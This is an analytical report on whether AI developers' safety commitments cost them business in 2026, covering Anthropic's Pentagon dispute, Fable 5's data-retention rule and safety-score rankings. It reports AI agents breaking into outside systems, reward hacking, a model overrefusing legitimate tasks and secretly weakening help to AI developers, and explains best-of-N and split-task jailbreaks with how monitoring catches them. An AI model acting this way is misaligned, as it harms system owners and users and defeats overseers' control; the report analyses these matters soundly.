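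Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

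In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Other agencies can use Claude, and so can contractors in their other work.

### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic's direct loss was small. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The largest contract Lin describes, the $200 million agreement, was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue.

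The indirect losses could be much larger. Anthropic told the district court that if every measure took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". For scale, $3 billion would be about 9 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic had an incentive to give a high estimate because it was asking for emergency protection. The measures were also not in full effect for long, because Lin suspended the ones before her on March 26 and only the second designation stayed in force.

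Anthropic now claims that the exclusion has cost it billions in missed business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No court has confirmed that amount. When the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation in April, the judges called the threatened harm relatively contained. They were weighing it against military needs during a war, so their description isn't an independent estimate of the loss. The loss is probably well above the value of the cancelled contracts, but outsiders can't tell whether it reaches the billions.

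More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, an agency with no military role. About 38,000 firms in Ramp's sample alone were paying Anthropic in October, so a hundred is a tiny fraction of its customers. But if those hundred included many of the large companies that provide most of its revenue, their doubts could have put a much larger fraction of that revenue at risk.

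A contractor may give up more of Claude than the law requires. Suppose a firm does a fifth of its work for the Pentagon and uses Claude for all of it, Pentagon work and otherwise. It could remove Claude from the Pentagon work and keep records to prove it, or it could switch to a supplier it can use for everything. Switching is simpler, but Anthropic then loses five times as much business. Hegseth's announcement probably made this worse, because he forbade contractors to have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Justice Department later told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Some customers had therefore worried about a broader ban than the government was willing to defend.

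Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protection. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in the filing. The day after the shares began trading, Michael repeated on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. The shares fell that day, but they had started falling before he spoke and the wider market fell too, so his remarks may have had little effect.

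The government did not give up Claude entirely. The Pentagon used it to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model. A supplier seems to have some protection, even in an open political fight, when the customer badly wants its product.

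#### Refusal or retaliation

How much of this loss came from Anthropic's commitment depends on which court was right about the government's motive. The government says it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, in which case the commitment caused the whole loss. Lin found otherwise. The same restrictions had applied for two years while officials praised Claude and gave Anthropic a high security clearance, and nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. On her account, a firm that refused quietly might have lost only the contract.

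Lin's reading fits the sequence of events better, but it is less reassuring for firms than it might seem, because governance commitments are public. A firm that keeps one can hardly hide its reasons when a customer as prominent as the Pentagon asks it to drop the commitment. But a public refusal doesn't always bring such a penalty. Google publicly abandoned Maven after a staff revolt during Trump's first term, and the government did not try to cut it off from other customers.

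The September ruling makes future refusals riskier for developers, whatever the motive was in this case. If it stands, the Pentagon can exclude a domestic supplier from its whole supply chain because the supplier openly limits what its product will do. A developer considering a similar restriction would have to account for losing its own Pentagon contract and all use of its product in defence contractors' Pentagon work. Supporters of the ruling may think this is right, because a contractor who builds on a restricted model passes the restriction on to the military.

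### The rivals that took the work

Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Sam Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater", but he had just lost a customer to OpenAI, so his description is no more neutral than Altman's. If Altman was right, OpenAI won the business with much the same limits as Anthropic's, and Anthropic lost it over how the limits were written and who would interpret them.

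The work has probably brought OpenAI little money so far. The Pentagon had given OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements in 2025 with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. If the new work is worth as much as the agreement Anthropic lost, it adds at most $25 million a quarter to OpenAI's $10 billion. Such work can grow, as Maven did, and a supplier that already has a security clearance and staff on site then has an advantage.

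OpenAI also lost some consumers, who objected to the deal and switched to Claude. The damage doesn't seem to have lasted. ChatGPT still has by far the most users, and OpenAI's paid adoption share was higher in October than in January.

### What Anthropic gained

Claude's consumer growth accelerated sharply in March. Sensor Tower attributes the start of this growth to OpenAI's defence deal and Anthropic's advertising campaign around the Super Bowl. On February 28, the day after Trump's order, Claude reached first place among free apps in Apple's American store. A chart position reflects recent downloads and is a poor measure of how many people keep using an app. In the third quarter, Claude still had only about 4 percent of the users in Sensor Tower's group.

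The Super Bowl took place on February 8, less than three weeks before the OpenAI deal. The growth followed both, so we cannot tell from the figures how much of it the advertisements caused. The two events may also have reinforced each other. For example, someone might have learned about Claude from an advertisement but installed it only after reading about the Pentagon. To separate the effects, we would need to compare similar groups of people who were exposed to only one of the events.

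In February, OpenAI also began showing advertisements in ChatGPT, which Anthropic's campaign mocked, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. So even the combined effect of the campaign and the dispute is uncertain.

Anthropic also gained business customers faster after the dispute began. Its paid adoption share on Ramp rose from 16.6 percent in October 2025 to 19.5 percent in January, about one point a month, and then to 34.4 percent in April, about five points a month. At the earlier pace, it would have reached about 22.5 percent in April, roughly 12 points below the actual figure. These figures come from different editions of Ramp's data and are approximate.

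The dispute probably explains a small part of those 12 points. In April, Anthropic also passed OpenAI in the number of Brazilian firms paying with Clara cards. Brazilian businesses had less reason to care about the Pentagon's contract terms or an American football advertisement, but they could buy the same models and coding tools. This suggests that most of the growth came from the products, although news of the dispute reached other countries.

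Anthropic may also have won some goodwill among researchers. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in the appeals court supporting Anthropic against the government, even though their employers were supplying that government. This goodwill could help Anthropic recruit, but its hiring advantage was already large in 2025.

At $20 a month, a subscriber pays $240 a year, so Anthropic would need about 420,000 additional subscribers to replace the $100 million a year from the cancelled agreement. Claude's app briefly overtook ChatGPT in downloads, so it could plausibly have gained that many, though serving them also costs money. Replacing $3 billion a year would take 12.5 million subscribers, which is much less plausible given Claude's share of users. Anthropic may therefore have recovered the value of the contract it refused, but it probably did not recover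 the larger losses it described to the court, if those losses were real.

Even then, the refusal did not make Anthropic lose its lead. It passed OpenAI in paying businesses the month after the Pentagon designated it a risk, and its third-quarter revenue was almost $7 billion higher than OpenAI's. That gap might have been wider without the dispute. A developer that depended on defence contractors for most of its sales would have found the same treatment harder to withstand.

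## Do customers leave because of safeguards, or stay because of them?

A developer can lose business because of a safeguard even if it turns nobody away. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on the condition that it could keep every prompt and output for 30 days. Some business customers had agreements for zero data retention, under which Anthropic kept no copy of their prompts or outputs. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned the research firm's clients that using the model voided such an agreement for that traffic, and that they could not opt out.

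This is the clearest case of a safeguard putting a company at a commercial disadvantage. Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular, a rival offered customers the opposite, and Anthropic changed course in less than three months.

The rule was narrower than some of the complaints suggested. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applied it only to Fable 5, the restricted Mythos 5, and future models of similar capability. Customers kept zero retention on every other Claude model. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Anthropic said that no employee could read the stored data by default, that a tamper-proof log recorded any access, and that it would not use the data for training. But The Decoder reported that Anthropic could keep conversations for up to two years if its systems flagged them as violations.

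### Why detection needs stored data

A filter that reads one request at a time has to judge each on its own. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. If each version has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

Any one of those requests might pass for an oddly worded question, and the attack is obvious only to someone who can see that the same account sent three hundred of them.

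A supplier that stores requests can combine weak evidence from many of them to identify attackers. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as other users to make a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the account is hostile is only about 0.02 percent. Each further request of this kind doubles the odds, if the requests are independent, so after 15 the chance is about 77 percent. A supplier that deletes each request after answering it can't combine the evidence, so its estimate stays at about 0.02 percent.

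An attacker can also split a task into parts that look harmless. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy gave the example of someone who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Stolen passwords pose a similar problem because a thief's requests may look like the real customer's until someone compares them with the account's past behaviour. Anthropic later described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

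Suppliers have a fairly good argument for keeping the text of conversations. In principle, a supplier could delete the text and keep only a running suspicion score for each account. That would catch known patterns, but the supplier could not search old conversations for a newly discovered kind of attack or check whether a flag was a false alarm. The argument for keeping the text for 30 days is weaker. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic says only that it must store data for a meaningful period, and never argues for 30 days specifically. A patient attacker can wait out any retention period, and a longer one leaves more data to steal.

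### Why regulated customers objected

Most of the customers who objected accepted that monitoring was useful, but they disliked that Anthropic would hold the data and that its staff might read some of it. A bank that lets a new supplier store sensitive data may have to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Law firms and drug companies have strict rules about who may see privileged documents or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers lack the training and clearance that these firms' own reviewers have.

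Stored data is also exposed to courts and thieves, even if the supplier keeps its promise not to misuse it. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, the court made the company keep conversations that its usual policy would have removed, even those that users had erased themselves, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention, because it had never stored their data.

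Microsoft was the most prominent objector. It told employees not to use Fable 5 while its lawyers and compliance teams reviewed the data retention rule, and pointed them to its own alternatives, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. Meanwhile, it was selling the model to business customers through GitHub Copilot and Foundry, as Free Press Journal noted. Microsoft both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, so it had a reason to steer staff to other products. But banks and law firms raised the same concern about confidential information.

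The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs widely cited tests of abstract reasoning, refused to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 because it would have had to hand over its secret questions (*Claude's Benchmark Problems*). The foundation's own spending on Claude can't have mattered much to Anthropic, but its refusal deprived Anthropic of an independent score that could have helped sell the model.

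*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says that many businesses declined Fable 5 because of its data retention rule, but gives no number. In its August risk report, Anthropic admitted that the rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", but called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. Anthropic made the commitment unilaterally, knowing that rivals might not match it.

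### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's reversal

OpenAI did not match it. On August 19 the company confirmed that approved business customers could use its most capable models with zero retention, and said it was testing a system called Private Safety Processing. Software would look for patterns in data held on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys the customer controlled. OpenAI would receive a label for the type of activity the software found, but not the conversation.

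Thirteen days later, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic had designed it with more than 100 customers, and eight members of a financial-sector security group had worked on it for months, so the design was probably a response to customer pressure rather than to OpenAI's announcement. That announcement may have had more influence on Anthropic's other decision that day, to let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero retention until the new system was ready. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) treats the change as a sign that business customers now influence how developers design safety systems.

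#### How the replacement works

The new system keeps the 30-day requirement and changes who holds the data.

1. The customer's prompts and Claude's outputs go into the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic deletes its temporary copies.
2. Anthropic's software, which the cloud provider runs in some versions, periodically scans the stored data for patterns across requests. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, stolen credentials, and agents that exceed their instructions.
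3. If it finds something, it creates a "Safety Case" that gives the type of harm and identifies the conversations without reproducing them.
4. The customer's security team investigates and reports back. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot read the conversations, its head of frontier safeguards told Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but customers pay for their own storage and have to staff the investigations. The arrangement suits a bank that wants to catch a thief using its account. It is less reassuring if the customer is the attacker, because the alert would go to the attacker. Anthropic could still suspend the account based on the alert, but would have to decide without seeing the evidence.

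Anthropic has only partly delivered the system. Abdullahi's article *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* reports that the company opened a public beta to eligible customers on November 23, after private tests with Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe. The beta runs on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that support for Microsoft's Foundry is still to come. On Anthropic's platform, the system covers requests made through the main programming interface but not uploaded files, batch jobs or managed agents, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).

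For about twelve weeks, some customers used Anthropic's most capable public model without the company storing the data it had called essential in August. Anthropic chose which customers were eligible and may have chosen ones it trusted. The October version of its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* confirms that everyone else with a zero retention agreement remained under the June rule. The case partly supports the view that companies weaken their commitments when keeping them starts to hurt. But Anthropic replaced the safeguard with one that may detect nearly as much.

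### Paid adoption before, during and after

If the rule drove many businesses away from Anthropic, its paid adoption share should have suffered from June and recovered from September. The table gives Ramp's shares as first published. The May figures and OpenAI's July figure are rounded and come from Kitson. Anthropic's June share is its July share minus the July gain reported in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis*.

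| Month (2026) | Retention rule | Anthropic | Anthropic's change in the month | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Not yet in force | 41% | not given | 39% |
| June | In force from June 9 | 42.4% | not given | not given |
| July | In force | 43.5% | +1.1 points | about 40% |
| August | In force | 43.8% | +0.3 | 39.8% |
| September | Waived for eligible customers | 43.8% | +0.3 | 40.6% |
| October | Waived for eligible customers | 44.8% | +1.1 | 40.6% |

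Anthropic's share rose more in July, the first full month of the rule, than in September, the first month of the waiver. (September's level matches the original August figure despite the gain because Ramp revised August down.) The October recovery could be a delayed effect of the waiver, but the whole market also picked up. The percentage of businesses paying any AI supplier rose by 0.4 points in August, 0.6 in September and 1.0 in October.

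Lock-in probably doesn't explain why customers stayed. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian says he has heard from businesses that customers have the upper hand in negotiations with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the contracts are not very restrictive.

However, paid adoption share can't detect most of the damage this rule could do, because a business that refused Fable 5 and kept using Claude Opus 4.8 still counts as an Anthropic customer. The better measure is spending on Fable, which was disappointing. Ramp wrote of its "mediocre adoption", and in Ramp's July figures, Fable 5 accounted for 8.0 percent of spending and Opus 4.8 for 28.0 percent (Willison, 2026). The ten Claude models listed add up to only 63 percent, so the total seems to include other suppliers. Fable received about 13 percent of the spending on those ten. Kharazian says in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that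 the customers behind these figures are somewhat more technical than the rest of Ramp's sample, so adoption elsewhere was probably lower still.

How much revenue Anthropic lost depends on what those customers bought instead. If a bank that had planned to spend $100 on Fable 5 used the same number of tokens on Claude Opus 5, which costs half as much, Anthropic lost $50. If the bank switched to OpenAI, Anthropic lost the full $100. Anthropic's total revenue still grew by about 47 percent in the third quarter, when the full rule was in force for two of the three months.

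### Other explanations for Fable's weak sales

Fable 5 had several other problems, and some of them probably mattered more than retention.

Soon after Fable launched, an export-control order took it off the market for a time. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* says the government's decision to limit Fable's rollout was the main reason Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June. When Fable returned to Amazon's cloud, AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* said it had stronger guardrails, so the product had changed too. Low spending in the first weeks is therefore weak evidence about customer retention.

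*Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* also reports that the Trump administration imposed the retention rule, which would mean the rule was not a voluntary commitment. But Anthropic called it "a decision" of its own and worried that competitors would not follow, a worry that would make little sense if the government had required the rule. Forrester noticed that the 30 days matched a period in a White House framework for sharing new models with the government, and this may have caused some confusion.

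Another problem was that Fable 5 sometimes passed requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, if they seemed to involve dangerous cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Anthropic said this happened in under 5 percent of sessions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators found that Fable refused about 35 percent of the tasks and flagged some science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Both figures can be right, because a hard technical test contains far more sensitive-looking material than ordinary office work. But a research team that wanted the best model for science might well have found Fable unreliable and left.

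Some of the downgrades were also secret. Anthropic's 319-page safety document revealed that Fable would quietly give weaker help to people developing advanced AI. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, after an outcry from researchers, the company apologised and made the downgrades visible within days. It defended the restriction partly on national security grounds and partly because its terms forbid customers to build competing models with Claude. The second reason protects Anthropic's business, so the company was not being penalised purely for caution. That same week, Anthropic asked customers for 30 days of their data, and the episode may still have made them less willing to trust the company with it.

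Price is probably the most important explanation. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In April, before Fable existed, Anthropic passed OpenAI, and Ramp's lead economist warned that Anthropic's costs could threaten its position. *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* reports that Uber had already spent its entire 2026 AI budget on Claude. In July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at a much lower price. Later that month, Anthropic released Opus 5, which cost half as much as Fable, beat it on two tests and came without the retention rule. Opus 5's safety filters also triggered about 85 percent less often, according to West Virginia University (2026).

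Opus 5 soon overtook Fable in business spending. It went on sale on July 24 and took 3.5 percent of that month's spending in eight days. Assuming Fable was on sale for all of July, Opus 5 sold about 1.7 times as much per day. Customers preferred Opus 5, but it was cheaper, less restrictive and free of data retention all at once, so their choice doesn't show how much retention mattered. Kharazian blames both cost and the retention rule for Fable's weakness but does not say how much each contributed.

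The reversal doesn't separate the two either. On the day Anthropic waived retention for some customers, it also released a better model, Fable 5.1, and made it 75 percent cheaper for the model to reread text it had already processed. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that typical work became 25 percent cheaper, which implies that rereading had been about a third of the bill. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra. A clean test would have required Anthropic to change only the retention rule, or to change it first for randomly chosen customers.

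### When safeguards fail

A developer can also lose business by having too few safeguards, or bad ones. In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people after it drew Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google had tried to stop the model from showing only white people and overcorrected. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4 percent the following Monday, and Google restored the feature later that year. The failure came from a badly tuned safeguard, so it doesn't show that customers punish firms for having none. It also seems to have done little lasting damage, given the size of Gemini's audience today.

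The scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, is a better example of weak safeguards. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and some children, into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it, regulators elsewhere opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature. Yet by October xAI was gaining American business customers faster than any other developer. Its paid adoption share rose 2.2 percentage points that month, to 6.3 percent. Kharazian attributes the rise to xAI's coding tools and a popular agent, and thinks the company could become a serious third competitor to OpenAI and Anthropic. Its share might have been higher without the scandal, but companies that buy coding tools evidently did not avoid xAI for long because of a consumer image generator.

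Business customers had more reason to worry about the agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026, because many customers were giving similar agents access to their own systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In August, the first full month after both disclosures, Anthropic's paid adoption share rose slightly and OpenAI's was roughly flat. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35 percent between the start of the quarter and late August, and its paid adoption share rose 1.1 points in September.

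Customers may have stayed partly because they had nowhere obviously safer to go. If only one of the two leading suppliers had had such an incident, the other could have used it in its sales pitch. The victims were also outsiders rather than customers. Customers might well react differently if an agent destroyed a large client's own database. Some consequences also arrive slowly. California, for example, did not sue OpenAI until November.

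The incidents have probably also made monitoring easier to sell. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards looks for human attackers and for agents that exploit software flaws or enter systems without permission. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that companies already monitor their employees for insider threats and now want help monitoring their agents. If so, a safeguard that customers resented in June could become a reason to choose Claude.

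### What buyers say and what they pay for

The strongest statements that buyers want such safeguards come from customers Anthropic chose to quote in its own announcement. Wells Fargo's security chief says the system gives the bank exactly what it asked for, and one professional services firm says it can now use AI in parts of its business where it couldn't before. Anthropic consulted more than 100 companies, including every American bank whose failure would threaten the global financial system. Help Net Security points out that these companies are a self-selected group of large buyers, not a survey of the market. None of them says how much it would pay.

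A choice experiment could estimate how much buyers would pay to avoid data retention. Researchers would ask buyers to choose between pairs of imaginary models that differ in accuracy, price, data retention and how often they refuse requests. Because the researchers set each feature separately, they could estimate its value separately. If buyers were equally likely to choose a model at $10 per million tokens that keeps no data and an otherwise identical one at $8 that keeps data for 30 days, avoiding retention would be worth $2 per million tokens to them. Real choices between Fable 5 and Opus 5 can't provide this estimate, because the two models differ in price, retention and refusals all at once.

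People who answer such questions don't spend real money, so they may exaggerate how much they value privacy or safety. In a large company, the engineer who answers may not be the one who decides. The engineer might accept data retention for a small discount, while the legal department would forbid it whatever the discount.

An average across buyers can mislead when some of them can't accept data retention at any price. Suppose 80 buyers in 100 would accept retention for a discount of $1 per million tokens, and the other 20 work under rules that forbid it. The discount would keep the 80 but lose the 20, who might include the banks that spend the most. Anthropic's regulated customers seem to have been in the second group. Moving the data into their own storage could satisfy their rules, which no price cut on Fable could have done.

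## Do firms with stronger commitments lose ground?

In 2026, the developers that score best for safety practice also have most of the users and most of the paying businesses. If commitments usually caused firms to lose their lead, these developers should be falling behind those with the weakest commitments. But only about half a dozen firms appear in both the safety scores and the market data, and the high scorers had other advantages. The pattern is evidence against a penalty for restraint large enough to outweigh everything else, but a moderate penalty could easily exist without being visible in this data.

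### How researchers score commitments

The scorecard for the 2023 White House commitments is the easiest to check, because each of its 30 indicators is a yes-or-no question. Wang and colleagues report that two team members separately scored all 16 companies and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, about 76 percent, and that the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI satisfied 25 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, Amazon and Meta 20 each, IBM 16, Nvidia and Salesforce 15 each, and Cohere 13. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each satisfied 11, and Apple satisfied 4. The order at the top means little, because one changed answer would have tied Anthropic with OpenAI.

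The companies did worst on protecting model weights and second worst on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where they averaged 34 percent. None satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. Their best result was 92 percent for watermarks and other ways of marking AI-made content, but many companies earned those points by making no images or audio. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps that a company's other actions undercut. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

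Only documents that the companies had published themselves could earn points, so the scores reward disclosure more than conduct.

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, tried to compare what AI companies say with what they do. They read the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, asked the four companies' chatbots about responsible AI, and searched technical reports from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek for terms such as "safety", "fair" and "privacy". The search found 391 such words in about 97,900, or 0.4 percent (the paper misprints this as .004 percent). OpenAI's report had 201, Google's 125 and DeepSeek's 65. They found nothing on any of the four websites about who in the company was accountable for irresponsible behaviour.

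The keyword count is a poor measure of conduct. More than half of DeepSeek's total comes from the word "open" and its variants, which in a technical report may just describe software that anyone can download. Longer reports also contain more keywords. The chatbots' answers are even weaker evidence, because a chatbot's statements about how its developer trained it are unreliable. Aaronson and Moreno say that a company whose chatbot behaves irresponsibly is likely to lose market share, but they don't test this.

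The broadest scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The newest edition, published in July, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across domains, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

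| Company | Score | Grade | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. If answering were unrelated to the score, this would happen once in 126 times. Responsible companies may be more willing to answer, but the graders also used the answers as evidence, and answering was one of the 37 indicators. xAI stopped answering in this edition and fell from fourth place to seventh. Another indicator gave credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which is as much a political position as a safety practice.

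Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, so it can't offer some of the protections that a hosted service can. That may explain part of its low score, but not why it has no published safety framework.

The index does look at some conduct. Its current harms domain includes test results for the companies' models, and this edition added indicators on serious incidents and military use. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" a few months after the Pentagon cut it off for refusing two military uses. But the index only uses evidence up to June 3, 2026, weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models. The Future of Life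 Institute itself warns that stated commitments at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't reliably reflect safety practice.

Tests of how models behave can produce a different order. In December the start-up Gray Swan published results from 17 benchmarks, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, Google's Argon was the best model at resisting malicious instructions hidden in a document. Argon and the cheaper Flash are different products, but a single safety score for Google would hide a large difference that customers might care about.

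### A rank correlation for six firms

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If stronger commitments make firms lose ground, ρ between safety scores and market position should be negative. The calculations that follow are original to this report.

Market position here means each assistant's share of users in May 2026, as reported in Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*. Sensor Tower (2026) counts unique users across apps and the web, which favors Claude compared with counting app users alone. Six developers appear in both the article and the July safety index.

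| Developer | Safety score | Rank | User share | Rank | Difference (*d*) | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 10.3% | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 46.4% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 2.01 | 3 | 27.7% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 2.5% | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 5 | 3.3% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 6 | 3.2% | 5 | 1 | 1 |

With no ties, the formula for *n* firms is

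ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 12, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 12) / (6 × 35) = 1 − 72/210 ≈ 0.66

Firms with higher safety scores therefore tend to have more users, but the correlation is not statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a ρ of 0.66 or more about 9 percent of the time (in 63 of the 720 possible rankings of six firms), and one at least that far from zero in either direction about 17 percent of the time. Significance at the 5 percent level would require a ρ of about 0.89 with six firms, about 0.79 with seven, or a perfect match with five.

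Small changes in the inputs move the answer a long way.

| Safety score | Market measure | Firms | ρ | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety index, July 2026 | Users, May 2026 | 6 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Safety index, December 2025 | Users, May 2026 | 6 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Safety index, July 2026 | Users, with Meta moved to first place | 6 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| White House commitments, end of 2024 | Users, May 2026 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
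| Safety index, July 2026 | Paying American businesses, September 2026 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The December edition ranked xAI above Meta (Fortune, 2025), and that difference alone raises ρ to 0.77. The third row allows for people who use Meta's assistant inside WhatsApp or Instagram. A count of standalone assistants probably misses many of them, and nobody knows where Meta would rank if the count included them all.

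In the last row, which uses Ramp's September data, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral rank in the same order by paid adoption share as by safety score. If the two were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 120. Google had 4.5 percent of businesses in January, close to xAI's 4.1 percent in September. Adding Google would give a ρ of 1 if it was still ahead of xAI in September, or 0.94 if xAI had just passed it. Either would be significant with six firms.

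That result deserves less weight than its statistical significance suggests. With five independent comparisons, there is about a 23 percent chance that at least one passes the 5 percent test by luck, though the exact chance differs here because the comparisons share data. Two of the five firms also have almost no paying American customers, with shares of 0.3 and 0.2 percent, and a few hundred businesses could reverse their order.

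#### Position and change

A firm can hold a large market share and still be losing ground, so safety scores are better compared with changes in market position. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Claude's monthly users rose from 60 million to 245 million, Gemini's from 533 million to 662 million, and ChatGPT's from 1.05 billion to 1.11 billion. In the December safety index, Anthropic came first, OpenAI second and Google third. The rank correlation (ρ) between safety score and user growth is 0.5 for these three firms, because Anthropic ranked first on both but Google grew faster than OpenAI. Three firms can be ranked in only six ways, so even a perfect match could easily be due to chance.

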